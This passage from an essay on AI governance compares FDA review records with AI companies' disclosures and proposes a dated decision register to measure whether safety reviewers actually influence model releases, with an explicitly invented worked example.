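The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. For its December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including published frameworks, whistleblowing policies, risk assessments and disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, the highest grade given. Some indicators are about conduct, so the index is somewhat better evidence of real practice than a score for a document. But the experts relied on public information and the companies' survey answers. They could not observe a release decision any better than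 other outsiders, and they might reward a company for explaining its review process well.

Nobody can yet tell whether the scores predict which reviews have influence, because there is no measure of influence at each company to compare them with. Even if there were, eight or 12 companies would give only a rough answer. For now the scores are most useful for finding powers that a company's policy gives to nobody, such as the right to delay a launch.

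### What the FDA publishes

Outsiders can see far more of an FDA decision. They can read how each committee member voted and look up the reasons in the minutes or transcript. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the 2007 FDA Amendments Act also requires the agency to post its main review documents within 30 days of approval. These must include a summary that notes disagreements within the review team, how the FDA resolved them, and why anyone disagreed with the conclusions. A senior official who disagrees with that summary must add a separate review. No AI law requires similar disclosures.

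This rule applies only to approvals. For decades the FDA generally kept its rejection letters confidential, so the public relied on what the drug's manufacturer chose to announce. Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *The BMJ*, compared 61 rejection letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and the releases they did issue covered only 14% of all the reasons for rejection that the FDA stated in the letters.

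Like a drug company's account of a regulator's decision, an AI company's account of a delayed launch is written by the party with the most to lose. But the AI company is describing its own decision, so there is no letter from someone else that could later contradict it. If anything, this gives the AI company more freedom in what it says.

The FDA has since begun publishing its rejection letters. In July 2025 it released more than 200 old letters about products it had later approved. That September it published 89 more, including some for products still without approval, and adopted a policy of publishing new letters promptly after sending them, with trade secrets removed. A researcher can now compare a committee's vote and objections with the FDA's stated reasons for rejecting a drug. Agreement on the reasons would be better evidence of the committee's influence than agreement on the verdict,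 though both could still have found the same flaw independently.

Even the FDA's record seldom shows which way the deciding officials were leaning before the committee met, because they don't have to write it down. Woodcock's early support for eteplirsen became public only because a subordinate appealed.

The table below lists what each source normally shows. The EU row describes what regulators receive, and the other rows describe what the public can see.

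| Source | Plan before the review | Reviewers' recommendation | Dissent | Final decision | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | No | Rarely | No | Yes, for released models | Partly |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | No | The process doesn't require one | Rarely; the 2025 pilot included an internal review | Yes, including some internal deployments | Yes, with redactions |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | No | No | METR's own disagreements, but not those of staff | Not their subject | They test the company's case that risk is low |
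| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | Yes, for released models | A general account of the process and a summary of the risks |
| EU code of practice (reports to the AI Office) | Not required | Only if the company includes it | Only if the company includes it | Yes | Yes, including how the company decided |
| SaferAI and Future of Life Institute ratings | No | No | No | No | No |
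| FDA records | Partly, in the briefing papers | Yes, if a committee voted | Yes, for committee votes and many approvals | Yes | Yes, now including most new rejections |

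## A decision record that would make influence measurable

An AI company could keep five dated entries for each release: the release plan from before the safety review, the reviewers' recommendation, the decision, the reasons for any override, and later changes. An outsider could use these entries to work out how often the company changed its plans after a review, and whether it made the changes its reviewers had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic probably write down much of this already, except perhaps the plan from before the review.

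### The five entries

| Entry | What it contains | When the company writes it | What an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release plan | Date, users, safeguards and any stages | Before the reviewers give an opinion | The release's grade on the outcome scale |
| Recommendation | Endorse, change or oppose; the exact changes requested; any dissent | Before the decision | How often reviewers object, and how often they are divided |
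| Decision | What the company will release, when and to whom, and who decided | On the day | Separate agreement rates for endorsements and objections |
| Reasons for an override | An answer to each point the company rejected | With the decision | Whether the company disputed the evidence or accepted the risk |
| Later changes | New safeguards, wider access, withdrawals | As they happen, for at least a year | Whether the company later made a change it had refused, or dropped one it had accepted |

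The plan has to be specific enough to compare with the actual release, such as a launch on 1 April to all paying customers with a filter against requests for help with pathogens, rather than a launch "in the spring with appropriate safeguards". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording pilots, staged releases, limits on user groups or regions, and who has the authority to withdraw a system. Recording planned stages keeps people from later crediting reviewers with a limit the company had always intended, such as starting with a few vetted testers.

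The register also needs an entry for every proposal, including internal deployments and models the company never released. Otherwise it will omit the blocked models.

The decision entry should name a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of SaferAI's study of 12 companies, found that those companies' policies often leave unclear who has the final say or a veto.

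The reasons for a release are the entry that companies are most likely to fill in badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment as documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead. But a company can give excellent reasons for going ahead without answering the reviewers' objection. Craven reported that the FDA seldom explains why it has approved a drug after an advisory committee voted against it, and committee members interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products* complained about this. The FDA's medical review of aducanumab was an exception. It has a "response and rebuttal" section that addresses the committee's concerns, and Daval and colleagues recommended it as a prototype. An AI company could answer its reviewers in a similar section one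 page long.

Including a field for reasons in a decision record doesn't guarantee that anyone will give them. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under an EU law requiring them to explain why they restrict content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking its work, but the result suggests that someone should read the entries as well as count them.

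The company should also record its reasons when it makes the decision because, as Brandes points out, a reader can't tell whether an account written later is a rationalisation. US courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and the agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. The same rule would suit AI companies. A company that overrode its reviewers on the grounds that a risk was small could not, after an accident, defend the decision as a response to a competitor.

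*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that the record should cover earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. That would capture some of the problems developers fix in anticipation of a review, which the five entries miss, but it would be a lot of work. It would be easier to attach to the plan a short list of the safeguards developers had already added and why.

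### Who would keep the record

The public doesn't need to read most of this. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an independent supervisor read the whole record, while the public learns that it exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The names of the challengers would stay with the supervisor, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public. (Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea.)

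An outside auditor is probably the best reader of the decision record. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, auditors spend months at the company, see its decision records, release checklists and escalation logs, and interview staff about how it really makes decisions. The paper loosely estimates that such an audit would cost $1 million or more. Checking a register of releases would add little to that cost. But auditors at this level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would detect careless records more reliably than forged ones.

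In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that accounting firms and evaluation firms such as METR could do such work together. Accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, and evaluation firms have the opposite problem. The paper also warns that organisation charts and board minutes reveal little about what staff do in practice. Approval emails and request tickets are better for tracing a particular event, such as a change to a launch date.

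A regulator could demand the record from an unwilling company and compare several companies, neither of which a private auditor can do alone. But companies may write less if they know a regulator will read it.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust already receives the decisions on each Risk Report along with the internal feedback, so adding the release plans would take almost no extra work. The Trust can't compare Anthropic with its competitors, though, and many companies have no similar body. Seven of the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors.

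The company could prove the date of a plan without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would almost certainly change if anyone edited a word. When the auditor later reads the plan, they can check it against the hash to confirm that it's the original. The company would also have to number its plans and show the auditor all of them. Otherwise, it could publish hashes of three plans and later show only the one that looked best.

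### A register of 24 proposals

Suppose a company sends its reviewers 24 proposals over two years. These numbers are invented.

| Recommendation | Proposals | Released as planned | Changed or delayed | Decisions that followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ask for changes | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Oppose | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 18 | 6 | 21 |

The company followed its reviewers in 21 of 24 cases, or 88%, the same rate that Daval and colleagues found at the FDA. In most of those 21 cases, the reviewers had endorsed the planned release, so following them required no change. A company that ignored its reviewers and released everything as planned would still have matched their advice in 15 of the 24 cases, or 63%.

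A better figure is how often the company acted on an adverse finding, meaning a request for changes or opposition to release. It did so in six of nine cases, or 67%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) runs from about 30% to 93%, so the executives might normally reject most objections or accept nearly all of them. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the company would need around 85 adverse findings, which would take almost 20 years at this pace.

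The register is much more informative about whether changes go together with adverse findings. All six of the changed releases were among the nine that drew an adverse finding. If the two were unrelated, the chance of all six falling among those nine would be about one in 1,600. The company and the reviewers could still have been responding to the same test results, but that would be a less likely explanation if the reviewers asked for something unusual, such as blocking one particular kind of request, and the company then added exactly that.

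Six of 24 releases changed, or 25%. This is the register's closest measure of influence, but it leaves out early fixes and may include changes the company would have made anyway.

The 67% also depends on what counts as following advice. If two of the five requested changes were only partly made, a strict count gives four out of nine, or 44%. And if the delayed model came out three months later with nothing fixed, it's hard to say that the company followed the reviewers who opposed its release. An auditor should decide what counts before seeing the results.

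### What pooling hides

If five companies each had this register, their combined total would be 30 of 45 adverse findings followed. The rate would still be 67%, but the interval would narrow to about 51% to 80%. Outsiders could then be fairly confident that the companies, taken together, act on objections more often than not.

The same total could come from very different companies:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Company D | Company E | Total |
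|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar companies | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 30 of 45 |
| Very different companies | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 30 of 45 |

In the bottom row, company E ignores every objection, but the pooled rate of 67% hides this. The narrower interval is also misleading there, because the calculation assumes that all 45 findings came from companies with the same underlying rate. Pooling can also mix different kinds of request. One company's reviewers may ask for small filters and another's for delays of several months, which executives will find much harder to accept.

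Publishing each company's counts beside the total would expose company E, but it wouldn't support a finer ranking. If one company followed eight of nine adverse findings and another followed four of nine, Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.13, so the gap could well be due to chance.

### How companies could game it

The easiest way to make a review look influential is to inflate the release plan beforehand. A company that intends to offer a model to 1,000 firms could file a plan to offer it to everyone, then cut the plan back after the review and record "access restricted". An auditor can catch this by comparing the plan with commitments that cost money to fake, such as reserved computing power, signed contracts and booked advertising. If the company has reserved only enough computing power for 1,000 firms, it probably never meant to serve the public.

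Companies could also raise their rate by collecting token objections. If the company in the example encouraged its reviewers to make 11 more trivial requests and accepted them all, its rate would rise from six out of nine (67%) to 17 out of 20 (85%). To guard against this, the reviewers or the auditor would grade each request as minor or major before the executives respond, and the two rates would be published separately.

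Unwritten objections are harder to deal with. A reviewer might raise a worry over lunch, learn that the launch date can't move, and then endorse the release. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a related trick, in which somebody logs a real challenge only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything, so that the record shows executives heard the dissent. Checking the paperwork won't reveal either problem because, as Brandes notes, a false record can pass every automatic check. An auditor could instead ask each reviewer privately once a year whether they had raised any objection that the record leaves out.

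The US government has decades of experience recording how reviews change decisions. A White House office, OIRA, reviews federal agencies' draft regulations, and an executive order requires the agencies to document the changes they make at its suggestion. GAO's *Regulatory Reform* checked 122 regulatory actions and found complete public documentation of those changes for about 24% of them. Another 17% had some documentation, and the remaining 59% had none to show whether OIRA had prompted any changes. A requirement to record a reviewer's influence may therefore produce a usable record only about a quarter of the time.

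Much of OIRA's influence also came before its formal review began. According to a passage quoted by POGO, a watchdog group, GAO found that a formal review could last a single day after weeks or months of informal review. GAO recommended that agencies document changes whenever they occur, but GAO's website marks the recommendation "Closed – Not Implemented". GAO made a similar recommendation in *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003), and OMB, the White House budget office that includes OIRA, disagreed with most of that report's recommendations.

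An AI company could do the same without meaning to cheat. Its reviewers might comment informally for two months while engineers revise the safeguards, and the company might file the finished plan the day before the formal review. The register would then show that the reviewers endorsed the plan and that the release did not change. To prevent this, the company should file its first plan at a fixed early point, such as the day the reviewers first get access to the model, and keep every later version. The effect of the informal comments would then appear as differences between versions.

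Some plans will still be missing. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. When a plan is missing, the auditor could at least list the release as "unknown" rather than let the company count it as unchanged.

### What the record would cost

Reviewers may be less frank if they know an outsider will read what they write. Some will soften their objections, and others may exaggerate them to avoid blame later. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said keeping records had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the change positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. Few respondents are likely to work at frontier AI companies, so the survey is only a rough guide. Withholding reviewers' names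 will help a little, though in a group of six, everyone will know who objected to the biology results.

Legal exposure is a bigger worry for the company. If a model causes harm, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a written warning that the chief executive rejected. Homewood and colleagues note that a record showing the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly may help to establish negligence. Company lawyers may therefore advise reviewers to write less. A law firm could do the checking under attorney-client privilege, which can protect the findings from disclosure in court, but that would also make it harder for the public to learn from them. Some exposure is useful anyway, since an executive who has to sign an override will probably think harder about it.

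Too much exposure can distort decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to judging surgeons by their patients' death rates, which encourages them to turn away the sickest. They would judge an executive on whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, even if the release turned out badly.

The record would also contain secrets. A plan may include launch dates and customers, and a recommendation may describe an unfixed hole in the safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, a person found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access data at the bank Capital One. Auditors can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive entries on the company's premises, on computers that log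 what they open. If the company redacts the public version, it could follow Anthropic's practice with Risk Reports of acknowledging each redaction and trying to give a brief reason.

Most of these drawbacks come from the detailed entries. The table of 24 proposals lists no launch dates, customers, names or flaws, so a company could publish one like it every year or two at little risk. Publishing one every month would be riskier, because if only one model came out that month, readers would know which model the reviewers had opposed.

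### Influence is not quality

A review can change a release for the worse. The favourable user trial of GPT-4o, for example, seems to have swayed OpenAI towards a launch it later called wrong. Reviewers might also insist on a filter that blocks honest biologists and barely slows an attacker, or delay an update that would have repaired a flaw in the model already on sale. The register would list both as advice the company followed.

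Executives can also be right to override reviewers. They may know that a safeguard the reviewers want will break something else, or the reviewers may be too cautious. A company that followed every objection might have excellent reviewers, executives afraid of being sued, or reviewers who ask only for what they expect to get. A good record doesn't show that the decision was right, either. Brandes separates whether a record is true and usable from whether the decision was right, and the FDA wrote its exemplary rebuttal in defence of aducanumab.

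The entry for later changes offers some evidence about the quality of the reviews. An auditor could check whether the problems reviewers predicted appeared after an override, and whether the safeguards they secured prevented harm or mostly inconvenienced customers. This works for common problems such as flattery or bad code, but poorly for rare disasters. If reviewers correctly warn of a 1% chance of catastrophe and executives release the model anyway, the executives will look right 99 times out of 100. For those cases, it would be more useful to give independent experts the evidence the reviewers had, without telling them what happened next, and ask what they would have recommended.
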